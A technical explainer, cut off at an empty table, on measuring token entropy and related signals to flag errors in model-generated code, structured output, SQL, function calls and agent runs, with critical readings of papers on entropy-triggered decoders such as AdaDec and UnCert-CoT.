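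Klassert trained such probes on programs from four open models. Each probe used the hidden state at a single token. All programs for the same problem were in either the training data or the test data. On LiveCodeBench, the best probes had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, with the highest value for Qwen3-Coder at the last token of the code.

This is far above the 0.52 to 0.64 for mean entropy, but the benchmarks and models differ. On BigCodeBench, when the prompt was a short instruction, the best probes scored only 0.64 to 0.73. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a probe at the first token of the response scored 0.86, before the model had written the program. The text of the program raised the score by only 0.04, so the probe's predictions may depend more on the problem than on the solution.

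One comparison uses the same programs for both kinds of signal. On a published set of Qwen3-Coder's solutions to LiveCodeBench, the probe had a Brier skill of 0.59, while calibrated scores based on the model's output probabilities had skills of 0.22 to 0.47. Even these lower skills were far above the near-zero skills that Rathnasuriya and Yang found, so the benchmark seems to account for much of the gap between the two studies. The set also includes responses that contain no program, which are easy to recognise as failures.

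Klassert also tested whether a probe that uses a sequence of hidden states does better when it is given only those of high-entropy tokens. It did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.90 when it was given only those of low-entropy tokens. However, the thesis divides entropy by its maximum, so its low-entropy cutoff of 0.33 would be about 3.9 nats with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Almost every token in a program is below that, so the "low-entropy" probe probably used nearly the whole program.

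For programs already known to be wrong, the best probe placed a faulty line among its top three in 81% of cases. But 42% of all lines in the wrong programs from Qwen3-Coder were labeled faulty, partly because some repairs rewrote large parts of the code. Three lines chosen at random from those programs would also often include a faulty one.

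## SQL, JSON, tool calls and other structured output

A few uncertain tokens have little effect on the mean entropy of a program. They can be even harder to notice in structured output, where a fixed format determines most of the tokens. Examples are SQL, the language of database queries; JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields; and tool calls, a model's requests for other software to run a function with given arguments. Brackets, field names and keywords usually have very low entropy, so the useful information is mostly in the few tokens that carry values.

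### One record, token by token

Suppose a shop uses a model to turn orders into JSON. A customer writes "Two blue shirts, please", and the model produces `{"quantity": 2, "size": "M"}`, although the customer never gave a size. In this invented example, `L` has a probability of 0.3 and `S` has 0.2 at the size token, and every other step has only one alternative token.

| Token written | Its probability | Entropy (nats) |
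|---|---|---|
| `{"` | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| `quantity` | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| `":` | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| `2` | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| `,` | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| `"` | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| `size` | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| `":` | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| `"` | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| `M` | 0.50 | 1.030 |
| `"}` | 0.999 | 0.008 |

The mean entropy per token is 0.11 nats, about the same as the entropy of the correct quantity. In a record with twenty fields and 80 tokens, the guessed size would add only 0.013 nats to the mean. If we measure entropy per field instead, we get 0.10 nats for the quantity and 1.03 for the size, so a reviewer knows to check the size. When a value has several tokens, the highest entropy or the sum is a better score than the mean, because low-entropy tokens would again pull the mean down. The same approach works for SQL if we measure entropy per node of the syntax tree, such as a table name or a comparison.

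Scoring each field separately also matters because long records often contain at least one mistake. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, tested GPT-5 on extracting 56 kinds of personal information from documents. The model got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of the records had no errors. Even a whole-record score that perfectly identified the incorrect records would therefore send more than half of all records to a reviewer without indicating which fields to check.

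Punctuation can also determine whether a field appears. If `size` is an optional field, a comma after `2` continues the record, and a closing bracket ends it without a size. A field that the model wrongly omits has no value tokens, so a check limited to value tokens can't flag it. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for data extraction, counts these omissions separately from values the model invents.

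### Entropy before and after constrained decoding

Many systems enforce the format with constrained decoding. At each step, the software finds the tokens that could continue a valid output, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the permitted tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of Z, a permitted token's probability rises from p to p/Z. This step, called masking, can change the entropy a lot.

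Suppose a better model has written the order up to `"size":` and assigns a probability of 0.90 to `null`, the JSON word for an empty value, 0.06 to a quotation mark and 0.04 to `0`. The entropy is 0.39 nats. But the shop's format requires text in this field, so the software masks every token except the quotation mark and writes that. Masking raises the quotation mark's probability from 0.06 to 1 and lowers the entropy to zero, which wrongly suggests that the model was certain of this token.

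The model then has to choose a size. Medium is a common default, so it might give `M` a probability of 0.96 and `S` and `L` 0.02 each, for an entropy of 0.20 nats. This low entropy would make the invented size look fairly safe. Masking removed the best evidence against the size, which came one step earlier, at a quotation mark.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes the same effect in a JSON object with a single value. Most steps only produce formatting, and at many of them only one token is valid, so the decoder writes that token regardless of its original probability.

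A better warning at such a step is −ln Z, which is large when the model gave little probability to the tokens the format permits. At the quotation mark it is −ln 0.06, or 2.81 nats. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives this quantity as a measure of how far masking moves the model's distribution.

Masking can also raise entropy. Suppose the customer asks for an extra-large shirt, but the format allows only `S`, `M` and `L`. The model gives `XL` a probability of 0.95, `L` 0.03, and `M` and `S` 0.01 each, so the entropy is 0.25 nats. After masking, `L` has 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, which raises the entropy to 0.95 nats. Masking probably lowers entropy more often, since it leaves fewer options, and *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026), a paper on recommending software services, found that its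 constrained decoder consistently did so.

*AdapTrack* (2025) proves that masking one step at a time also changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. Suppose a form accepts only "New York" and "San Diego", and a model gives `New` and `San` 0.5 each. After `New`, it gives `York` 0.9. After `San`, it gives `Diego` only 0.1, because `Francisco`, which the form doesn't accept, is more likely. Without masking, "New York" has a probability of 0.45 and "San Diego" has 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. With masking, each has 0.5, because the decoder has to write `Diego` once it has written `San`. The probabilities after masking are therefore not the model's probabilities for the valid answers, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

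Systems can still use constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, with the same prompt and reasoning, constraining the final answer generally improves it, because masking removes invalid outputs and moves their probability to valid ones. A system with access to the original probabilities can record the entropy and Z before applying the mask.

### When a required field has no answer

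The invented shirt size is an example of a common problem. If the source lacks a value that the format requires, the model can only produce a valid record by making one up.

*PhantomFill* (2026) asked models questions that the available evidence couldn't answer and changed only the output format. The formats were ordinary prose, JSON with an option for insufficient evidence, and JSON with required fields and no such option. In the last format, GPT-5.5 and all nine open models tested (0.8 to 26 billion parameters) made up an answer every time. When every field allowed "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 chose it every time.

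The type of field also mattered. When GPT-5.5 was required to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, it chose one in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quotation in 20 trials, because that field accepted free text and the model could write a disclaimer there. Fixed lists without an option such as "unknown" are therefore the riskiest fields, and masking also removes the most evidence of doubt from them.

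Adding "not stated" to the list lets the model choose it. Even if the model chooses another value, the probability of "not stated" counts towards the entropy at that step. In the shirt example, a model that gave 0.45 to "not stated" and 0.5 to `M` would have high entropy even after masking.

### Entropy as a filter for SQL queries

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, scored each query by its highest token entropy, reasoning that a query is only as reliable as its least certain token. They did this for two fine-tuned T5 models and two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. A fifth system used GPT-4, and they scored its queries by average log-probability because they didn't have GPT-4's full token distribution.

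Three of the four test sets differed from the training data by having unfamiliar databases, new query structures or longer queries. The fourth, EHRSQL, consists of questions about hospital records, some of which the database can't answer. The researchers used part of the test data to fit a filter and the rest to evaluate it. Their best filter fits two bell curves to the scores, one for correct queries and one for wrong queries, and rejects a query if its score more probably comes from the curve for wrong queries.

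On average, this filter caught 79.8% of the wrong queries. The paper also gives an average "false discovery rate" of 0.364, which must be the share of all queries that were correct but rejected, because the researchers subtract it from the system's accuracy and it equals the accuracy whenever a filter rejects everything. The term normally means the share of rejected queries that were correct.

Before filtering, about 61% of the queries were correct. The results for the 20 combinations of system and test set imply that the filter let through only about a third of the queries, of which 77% were correct. More than half of the queries it rejected were also correct, which makes the filter much less attractive.

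The results depend strongly on the data. These figures are calculated from the published results for two of the models:

| Model | Test set | Correct before filtering | Queries let through | Correct among those let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | Hospital records | 71% | 65% | 96% |
| T5-3B | Unfamiliar databases | 71% | 32% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B, fully fine-tuned | Hospital records | 64% | 62% | 82% |
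| Llama 3 8B, fully fine-tuned | Unfamiliar databases | 73% | 35% | 81% |

The filter works well for T5-3B on hospital records, but for Llama on unfamiliar databases it rejects almost two thirds of the queries to raise accuracy by eight percentage points. Unfamiliar databases probably raise entropy in correct queries too, because the model has to choose among names it has never seen.

On the hospital data, the filter was better at catching queries written for unanswerable questions than at catching wrong queries for answerable ones. Wrong queries from the T5 models were no easier to catch when they were longer or had more tables and columns.

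### Finding the wrong part of a query

A user can't tell from a single score for a whole query which part to repair. If a model writes `SELECT name FROM artists` but the table is called `artist`, only the table name is wrong. In *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL*, Hasson and Guo (2025) trained a classifier to find such errors in queries that OmniSQL-7B wrote for the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD.

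Hasson and Guo split each query into the nodes of its syntax tree and compared these with a correct query, allowing harmless differences such as `a = b` in place of `b = a`. Their classifier predicted whether each node was wrong from 72 features, such as whether a column exists in the database and whether the two sides of a comparison have compatible types. Their baseline was the mean log-probability of the tokens in the node.

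| Type of node | Share of all nodes | Wrong | Classifier, AUROC | Mean log-probability, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 13.1% | 0.765 | 0.491 |
| Identifier | 40.1% | 9.7% | 0.639 | 0.514 |
| Column | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.569 | 0.493 |
| Literal value | 6.0% | 10.4% | 0.696 | 0.424 |
| Table | 5.7% | 4.7% | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Table alias | 4.9% | 6.6% | 0.615 | 0.542 |

The paper reports an overall gain of 27.44%, which is the percentage-point difference between 76.51% and 49.07%. Much of this gain seems to come from differences between types of node. The five types in the table make up 72% of all nodes, and at most about 10% of each type are wrong. The overall error rate is 13.1%, so about 24% of the remaining nodes must be wrong. A classifier can therefore score well overall just by learning which types are often wrong. Within a type, the classifier's advantage ranges from 0.27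 for literal values to zero for tables.

The classifier also did worse on databases it hadn't seen in training. On three of these, its overall AUROC was 0.695 when trained on other BIRD databases and 0.665 when trained on a large synthetic dataset. Mean log-probability scored 0.485 on the same three databases, still no better than guessing.

This is strong evidence against using mean log-probability to find errors in this model's SQL, but weaker evidence against using entropy, because Hasson and Guo didn't test the highest entropy within a node. Fine-tuning may be part of the problem, since the fine-tuned model that Chen and colleagues studied gave nearly all the probability to one token even at the branching points where its lists of tables and columns went wrong.

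The labels also don't cover omissions, because a missing `WHERE` clause has no node to mark as wrong. Entropy could in principle help detect these errors, since the model had to either continue the query or end it where the clause should have been.

### Invoices and other documents

Extracting data from scanned documents adds a source of error that the model's probabilities may not reflect. If a smudged 8 looks like a 3, the model can predict `3` with almost no entropy.

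In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) studied this at Perfios, which makes document-processing software. GPT-4o extracted fields such as dates and tax numbers from real invoices. Kumar trained classifiers on 1,072 of these fields to predict which values were wrong, and tested them on another 267, of which about 71 were wrong.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Mean log-probability of the value | 0.705 |
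| Agreement among five extractions | 0.744 |
| Classifier using log-probabilities and entropy | 0.880 |
| Classifier using text-recognition signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier using all signals | 0.928 |

The jump from 0.705 to 0.880 shows that token probabilities contain much more information than their mean, but not how much entropy contributes. The classifier uses the mean, minimum and spread of the log-probabilities, and the average, maximum and 90th percentile of entropy. It gets these values from two separate extractions and also uses the field type. Training on labelled examples probably helps too. The entropy is calculated from only the five most probable tokens.

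Kumar attributes the strong result for the text-recognition signals to the cause of the errors. The recognition software's confidence measures whether the document is legible, while the log-probabilities measure how sure the model is about what it read. However, the text-recognition signals also include a check for whether the extracted value appears anywhere in the recognised text, which directly tests for invented values. With only 71 wrong fields, the difference between 0.880 and 0.896 could also easily be due to chance.

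The full system compares two ways of reading the document. The model tends to invent missing values when it has to fill in each field, and to overlook things when it lists whatever information it finds. Disagreement between the two readings suggests an error that repeating either one might not reveal. Leaving out the second reading lowered the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.911.

Kumar also claims 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts the 80% of fields it is most confident about. This can't be right, because only about 73% of all the fields were correct, so a perfect confidence score would give at most 92% accuracy. The 99.1% may describe a smaller group, since the paper's abstract gives the same figure for the "top confidence band".

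*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) measured the uncertainty of a second model. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that can read images, then located each value on the page. A classifier used the log-probabilities of the location tokens to predict whether the extracted value was correct. Its AUROC was 0.730 on documents similar to its training data, and adding the small model's internal activations raised it to 0.914.

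The activations still helped on two new sets of forms, but the gain was at most a little over half as large. The AUROC rose from 0.451 to 0.543 on one set, which is still close to guessing, and from 0.690 to 0.795 on the other. The classifier's probabilities also became badly calibrated on both sets. A company using this kind of classifier will therefore probably need to label some of its own documents. On one of the new sets, about 120 labelled fields raised the AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 for predicting whether the marked location was right.

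Goh and Mueller compared scores for detecting wrong records on four datasets. Average token log-probability was inconsistent, with large differences between models. They couldn't test it on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which didn't return log-probabilities. Their own method, which asks GPT-4.1-mini to check each record in five different ways, did best on every dataset. Both work at Cleanlab, the company that developed this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

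### Function calls

A wrong function call can do harm, for example by transferring money or deleting data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can identify wrong calls before the software runs them. The study used eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Some tasks offered several functions to choose from, and some needed more than one call.

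Most of the scores use the surprisal of the tokens in a greedily decoded answer, so they depend on the largest probability at each step, not on the entropy of the whole distribution. The study also tested semantic entropy with ten samples per request. The AUROC values below are averages over the eight models:

| Score | Tasks with a valid call | The same, plus calls made when no function was suitable |
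|---|---|---|
| Sum of surprisals | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Highest surprisal | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Mean surprisal | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy, identical text only | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, identical syntax tree | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The two versions of semantic entropy differ in which calls they treat as equal. `play(artist="Maroon 5", duration=15)` and `play(duration=15, artist="Maroon 5")` do the same thing, but grouping by identical text counts them as two answers, which needlessly raises the entropy. Grouping by syntax tree ignores argument order and counts them as one. The syntax-tree version had a better AUROC in eight of ten comparisons, usually by 0.01 to 0.03.

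Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, had no clear advantage over adding up the surprisals of one answer. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to general-knowledge questions, so the samples were often the same. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B added `year=1882` to a call that shouldn't have had a year. Its token probabilities showed slight uncertainty about the extra argument, but every sample meant the same as the original answer. The sum of surprisals can still reflect uncertainty too small to change any of the ten samples. On the tasks with a valid call, semantic entropy caught up when the temperature was raised to 1.5 or 30 samples were drawn.

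Ye and colleagues also tried leaving out tokens that only complete the syntax. They kept tokens that specify a function, argument or value, and punctuation that determines whether another argument or call follows. For one model, this kept 54% of the tokens. The AUROC for the sum of surprisals rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the gain wasn't statistically significant across models.

The gain is small because the fixed syntax that makes up so much of a function call consists of near-certain tokens, which add almost nothing to a sum. These tokens lower a mean, but if every call has a similar proportion of them, all the means fall by about the same factor and the ranking stays the same. This dilution matters more when outputs differ greatly in their amount of fixed text, or when a user applies a threshold from ordinary prose to JSON.

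Removing the syntax tokens reduced the calibration error of the summed score from 0.147 to 0.091. Refusing the 30% of requests that were most uncertain by this version of the score raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on the tasks that required several calls and a choice of functions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong call is compared with a refused one.

The study covers only single requests to fairly small models, partly because the strongest open models were too large for the researchers' hardware.

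### Agents that use tools

In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured entropy in agents that called either a search engine or a Python interpreter and read each result before continuing. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each result, to a higher level than in the early stages of reasoning. The rise was larger after search results than after Python output. The researchers attribute this difference to the richer text that a search returns, whereas Python often returns a single number.

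A rise in entropy after a tool result doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. A page of search results may suggest several reasonable next steps, and the model's first words depend on which one it takes. An entropy threshold learned on ordinary text would probably raise many false alarms after tool results. Comparing each step with other steps at the same distance from a tool result would make more sense.

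In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared runs that ended in right and wrong answers. They tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on difficult mathematics and science questions, both without tools and with three programs that let a model act as an agent. They calculated entropy from only the most probable tokens. After a tool result, entropy often fell as the model continued writing, whether the final answer was right or wrong. This is compatible with the rise that Dong and colleagues found, since entropy can jump when the result arrives and then decline.

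Some long runs had low average entropy but still ended in a wrong answer, both when the models worked without tools and when they used OpenCode, one of the three agent programs. Repetition may be one reason, because text that keeps repeating the same steps is easy to predict. On one set of questions, 36.8% of the wrong OpenCode runs contained repetitive cycles. But the share was 39.4% for ZeroClaw, another of the programs, so repetition alone may not explain the low entropy under OpenCode.

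Averaging entropy over an agent's whole run can hide uncertainty about the most important decisions. An agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short call that deletes a file, and uncertainty about which file to delete would barely affect the average. The system should score that call using only the tokens in its function name and arguments, and check the score before running the call. This check can still miss a wrong file name that came from an earlier search, because the model may copy it with almost no entropy.

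## What happens when decoding reacts to high entropy

A decoder can respond to high entropy during generation, for example by comparing alternatives before choosing a token. If more of the generated programs then pass their tests, that is some evidence that high entropy marks steps where the top-1 token is wrong. The evidence is indirect because the result also depends on how the decoder responds. Even when the top-1 token is wrong, the decoder can replace it with another wrong token, and a good method of choosing tokens might work equally well at steps selected without entropy.

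### How AdaDec reranks tokens

AdaDec, the decoder that He and colleagues built around their learned thresholds, uses greedy decoding until the entropy at a step exceeds the model's threshold. It then takes the three most probable tokens and lets the model continue from each one with five more tokens, chosen greedily. A candidate's score is the mean log-probability of its six tokens:

score = (1/6) × [ln p(candidate) + Σ ln p(lookahead token)]

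AdaDec keeps the first token of the continuation with the highest mean log-probability, discards the lookahead tokens and moves on to the next step. Unless a program ends early, all three continuations have six tokens, so the one with the highest mean is also the most probable.

Here is how this could work in the earlier `intersperse` example, with invented values for the lookahead:

| Candidate | Its probability | Product for the next five tokens | Product for all six | Score |
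|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.325 | −0.187 |
| `result` | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.329 | −0.185 |
| `if` | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 | −0.334 |

AdaDec writes `result`, which begins the correct solution. This token scores slightly higher than `return` because the model's predictions after `return` were less certain. AdaDec couldn't have chosen `if` even if the five tokens after it had been certain, since 0.15 is below 0.325.

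He and colleagues illustrate the method with the HumanEval+ task `check_dict_case`. The function should return True if a dictionary's keys are all lower-case strings or all upper-case strings. In one example in the prompt, a key is the number 8, and the function should return False. With greedy decoding, the model wrote `all_lower = all(k.islower() for k in keys)`, which crashes on the 8 because numbers have no `islower` method. At the start of that line the entropy was 2.20 nats, above all nine learned thresholds, and the three candidates were `if`, `all` and `lower`. AdaDec chose `if`, and the code it went on to generate checked that every key was a string.

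Entropy flagged the right step, but the lookahead probably ended before reaching the subtle bug that the paper says entropy helped prevent. Five tokens after `all` reach about as far as `all_lower = all(`, and the faulty call to `islower` comes later, so the score couldn't reflect the crash. `if` won because the model assigned its continuation a higher probability, and that continuation happened to lead to a correct program.

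### AdaDec's gains and their size

He and colleagues compared AdaDec with greedy decoding, with AdapT (an older method described below) and with beam search, which keeps the three most probable partial programs at every step. The table gives average changes from greedy decoding over the same nine models of up to 8 billion parameters:

| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DevEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 164 | 378 | 238 |
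| AdaDec, pass@1 (points) | +3.6 | +7.6 | +4.5 |
| Beam search, pass@1 (points) | +3.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| AdapT, pass@1 (points) | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| AdaDec, time per problem (seconds) | +0.75 | +0.32 | +7.47 |
| Beam search, time per problem (seconds) | +7.35 | +2.13 | +24.62 |

AdaDec did better than greedy decoding in all 27 combinations of model and benchmark, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be luck. Its advantage over beam search is less consistent. AdaDec did better than beam search for eight of the nine models on MBPP+ and seven on DevEval, but on HumanEval+ beam search did better for four models and tied for a fifth. Across all nine models on HumanEval+, AdaDec solved 53 more problems than greedy decoding and beam search solved 45 more, a difference of less than one problem (0.6 points) per model.

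Three Qwen3 models account for 72% of the total gain on MBPP+. Their pass@1 rose by 10.8 to 20.9 points, while the other six models gained 3.2 points on average. With greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B passed only 29% of these problems, fewer than the 1.7-billion-parameter version (38%), so something other than programming ability was probably holding it back. He et al. mention that greedy decoding can get stuck in repetitive loops or produce long, nonsensical output. With Qwen3-0.6B, AdaDec took less time per problem than greedy decoding, which suggests that its programs were shorter. Some of the largest gains may therefore come from avoiding loops and nonsense rather than from correcting a wrong operator or statement.

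AdaDec paused at 6.75% of steps on average, and at between 0.85% and 12.17% depending on the model and benchmark. If the three candidates run in parallel, each pause adds five passes through the network. On DevEval, where the average pause rate was 7.7%, these passes would add 39% to the computation, close to the measured 37% increase in time. Time increased by only 12% on HumanEval+ and 11% on MBPP+, probably because some outputs became shorter.

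Small changes in the settings can change the number of problems solved by a few. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on HumanEval+, pass@1 was 65.2% at a lookahead of five tokens, 62.8% at two, and between 63.4% and 64.6% at six to nine. Five was the best value, and HumanEval+ is also one of the benchmarks on which the paper reports its gains. Qwen2.5-7B solved two fewer problems with a fixed threshold of 1.2 nats than with the learned threshold of 1.17.

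The results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B suggest that AdaDec usually fails to fix a program even when high entropy correctly signals an error. Greedy decoding failed on 47 of the HumanEval+ problems. In the drift-point study of the same model, slightly more than half of the failing programs had a drift point with entropy above the threshold, so AdaDec should have had a chance to fix about 25 programs. The number of passing programs rose by only four. The paper reports only the totals, so AdaDec may have repaired more than four programs and broken others.

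### Is entropy responsible for the gain?

AdaDec reranks candidate tokens only at high-entropy steps, so comparing it with greedy decoding doesn't separate the effect of reranking from the effect of using entropy to choose the steps. To separate them, the researchers would have to apply the same reranking at other steps, which they didn't do. Beam search isn't a suitable control because it also selects differently. It keeps several candidate programs for many steps, while AdaDec chooses a token after looking five tokens ahead.

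Reranking the same number of randomly chosen steps would be a simple control, but too easy for AdaDec to beat. At most steps the top-1 token has nearly all the probability, so reranking would not change it. If the top-1 token has probability 0.98 and the second token 0.02, reranking picks the second only if the five tokens after it are, taken together, about 49 times as probable as the five after the top-1 token. A harder test would compare reranking at flagged steps with reranking at steps of moderate entropy, or at the first token of every line.

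He and colleagues came closest to this when they lowered the entropy threshold for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B by half a nat. This almost tripled the number of flagged steps, and pass@1 fell from 65.2% to 63.4%. Reranking at moderate entropy therefore seems to have done slightly more harm than good, but the difference is only three problems.

*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, with a different remedy. At selected steps, the model predicts the next token twice, once normally and once with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added to the text. The method then favours tokens that are more probable without those words. A token with normal probability p, and probability q with the words added, scores 1.5 ln p − 0.5 ln q. For example, if two tokens have normal probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 with the words added, they score −0.86 and −0.57,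 so the second token overtakes the first.

The researchers applied this guidance to different sets of steps while Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems from the 2024 AIME. The cutoff is presumably in nats:

| Steps with guidance | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 73.75% |
| All | 73.34% |
| Entropy of 1.5 or less | 71.67% |
| Entropy above 1.5 | 78.34% |

Guidance helped only at the high-entropy steps, as one would expect if the top-1 token most needs changing there. However, each figure averages eight runs on the same 30 problems, so the gain amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 240. The low-entropy test also probably changed about thirty times as many steps, since only 3.3% of this model's steps on the paper's other benchmarks had entropy above 1.5.

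The study also tested a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which averaged 88.7% on six benchmarks without guidance, 86.0% with guidance at every step and 89.7% with guidance only when entropy was above 1.0. It had little room to improve on code, where the best threshold solved one more problem on HumanEval+. Yang and colleagues tried five thresholds on the same benchmarks they reported, so picking the best one afterwards makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

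### Why reranking can't repair a confident mistake

In the earlier function `count_passes`, the model gave the wrong operator `>` a probability of 0.98 and the correct `>=` a probability of 0.02, so the entropy was far too low for AdaDec to pause.

Pausing wouldn't help anyway, because both operators are followed by the same text, `pass_mark:` and then the indented line below it. If the model finds this text equally predictable in both cases, the lookahead adds the same amount to both scores and `>` stays 49 times as probable. `>` would also stay ahead if the model gave it 0.55 and `>=` 0.45. AdaDec can correct a wrong token only when that token makes the model noticeably less sure within the next five tokens, and a wrong comparison or constant often doesn't.

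A wider search has the same limitation if it still selects by the model's probabilities. It may find a more probable continuation than the greedy one, but if the model gives a wrong program the highest probability, a perfect search will return that program. The guidance from Yang and colleagues could in principle do better because it uses a second prediction. But to overturn the 0.98 prediction, adding "OUTPUT ERROR" would have to make `>` more than 100,000 times as probable as `>=`.

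Fixing such an error takes information that the original probabilities don't contain, such as a test result or a separate model's judgment of the output. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) combines an entropy threshold with a separate judging model. When entropy exceeds the threshold, the system goes back to that token and generates several continuations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to assess mathematical reasoning then scores them. The scores can override the original model's preference, but only at steps where entropy exceeded the threshold.

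The researchers report that 39 of the 50 high-entropy spikes they examined led to a flawed reasoning step. They give no matching figure for steps without a spike, so the count doesn't show how much a spike raises the risk. They also tried a range of thresholds, from branching at every reasoning step to never branching. For Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 82.4% with branching at every step, 69.0% with a threshold of 0.5 bits, 84.9% with a threshold of 3 bits (2.1 nats) and 78.4% with no branching. For the smallest Llama model, branching at every step gave higher accuracy than every threshold tested on the same problems.

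These comparisons don't isolate entropy either. The two ends of the range differ in more than the threshold, because one is beam search guided by the judge and the other is voting among complete answers. The choice of judge can also matter as much as where the system branches. For the small Llama model on MATH-500, replacing the judge changed accuracy by about five or six points, while switching between branching everywhere and branching at high entropy changed it by less than two. For Qwen3-1.7B, where to branch mattered slightly more than which judge to use.

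### Decoders with other triggers and remedies

AdapT, an earlier method, adjusts the sampling temperature where uncertainty is usually high, without measuring entropy. In *Hot or Cold?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) had a 2-billion-parameter model predict reference programs and ranked the tokens in each program by their loss (surprisal). The first tokens of lines averaged between the 69th and 73rd percentiles, depending on the dataset, and those of indented blocks averaged between the 80th and 83rd. AdapT therefore samples the first token of a block at a higher temperature than the rest.

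A group with several of the same members later developed UnCert-CoT, which they present in Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*. It measures uncertainty at the first token of each line and has the model reason in words when uncertainty is high. EDEN, from the paper by Evans and colleagues, has no single threshold and explores more alternatives as entropy rises. The four decoders compare as follows:

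| Decoder | When it reacts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AdapT | First token of a code block | Samples at a higher temperature |
| AdaDec | Any step with entropy above a learned threshold | Reranks three tokens after a short lookahead |
| UnCert-CoT | First token of a line, if entropy is high or the top two probabilities are close | Samples five lines of reasoning, each with a line of code, and keeps the code the model is most confident in |
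| EDEN | Every step, with more branches at higher entropy | Keeps up to five partial outputs and returns the most probable one |

AdapT's original results are for several attempts at each problem. With 15 attempts, CodeGeeX-13B solved 40.9% of HumanEval using AdapT and 36.0% using the best fixed temperature. CodeGen-2B solved 43.9% with either method. Raising the temperature at uncertain points makes the attempts more varied, which raises the chance that one of them works. It doesn't favor better tokens within a single attempt, which may explain why AdapT gained so little in He and colleagues' pass@1 tests.

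UnCert-CoT's results are for single programs. Zhu and colleagues tested it on HumanEval and on MHPP, a set of 210 harder Python problems:

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Entropy trigger | Gap trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | HumanEval | 48.1% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MHPP | 24.7% | 26.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval | 59.1% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
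| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MHPP | 32.9% | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B | HumanEval | 42.6% | 46.3% | 47.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | MHPP | 16.2% | 19.0% | 18.1% |

The paper's headline improvement of 6.1% on MHPP is a relative gain, from 24.7% to 26.2%, or three more problems. Another table in the paper gives the greedy result as 23.3%, which would make the gain six problems. Qwen2.5-Coder solved one more problem on HumanEval and two more on MHPP. Entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities worked about equally well as triggers, so these results give no reason to prefer entropy.

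Most of DeepSeek-Coder's large gain on HumanEval may come from the reasoning rather than its timing. An existing method that makes the model plan every program before writing it scored 54.2%, only two problems below UnCert-CoT with the entropy trigger. On MHPP the same planning method scored 19.0%, well below greedy decoding, so selective reasoning seems to help on harder problems. The five samples also matter, because with a single line of reasoning at each flagged step, the entropy-triggered version scored 22.9% on MHPP, lower than greedy decoding.

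UnCert-CoT divides entropy by its maximum, and its entropy-triggered version beat greedy decoding at thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3, or 2.1 to 3.1 nats for DeepSeek-Coder's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Below 0.1, or about 1.0 nats, it did worse than greedy decoding, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. AdaDec, which reranks tokens instead of adding reasoning, uses a threshold of 1.13 nats for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The best threshold therefore depends on what the method does when entropy is high, since needless reasoning can spoil a correct line, while needless reranking usually keeps the top-1 token.

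EDEN sets its number of branches at each step to 5 × H / ln V, rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of one. Here H is the entropy and V is the vocabulary size. Evans and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama-3.2-3B, with a limit of 400 tokens per answer:

| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Beam search | EDEN | Expansions by EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
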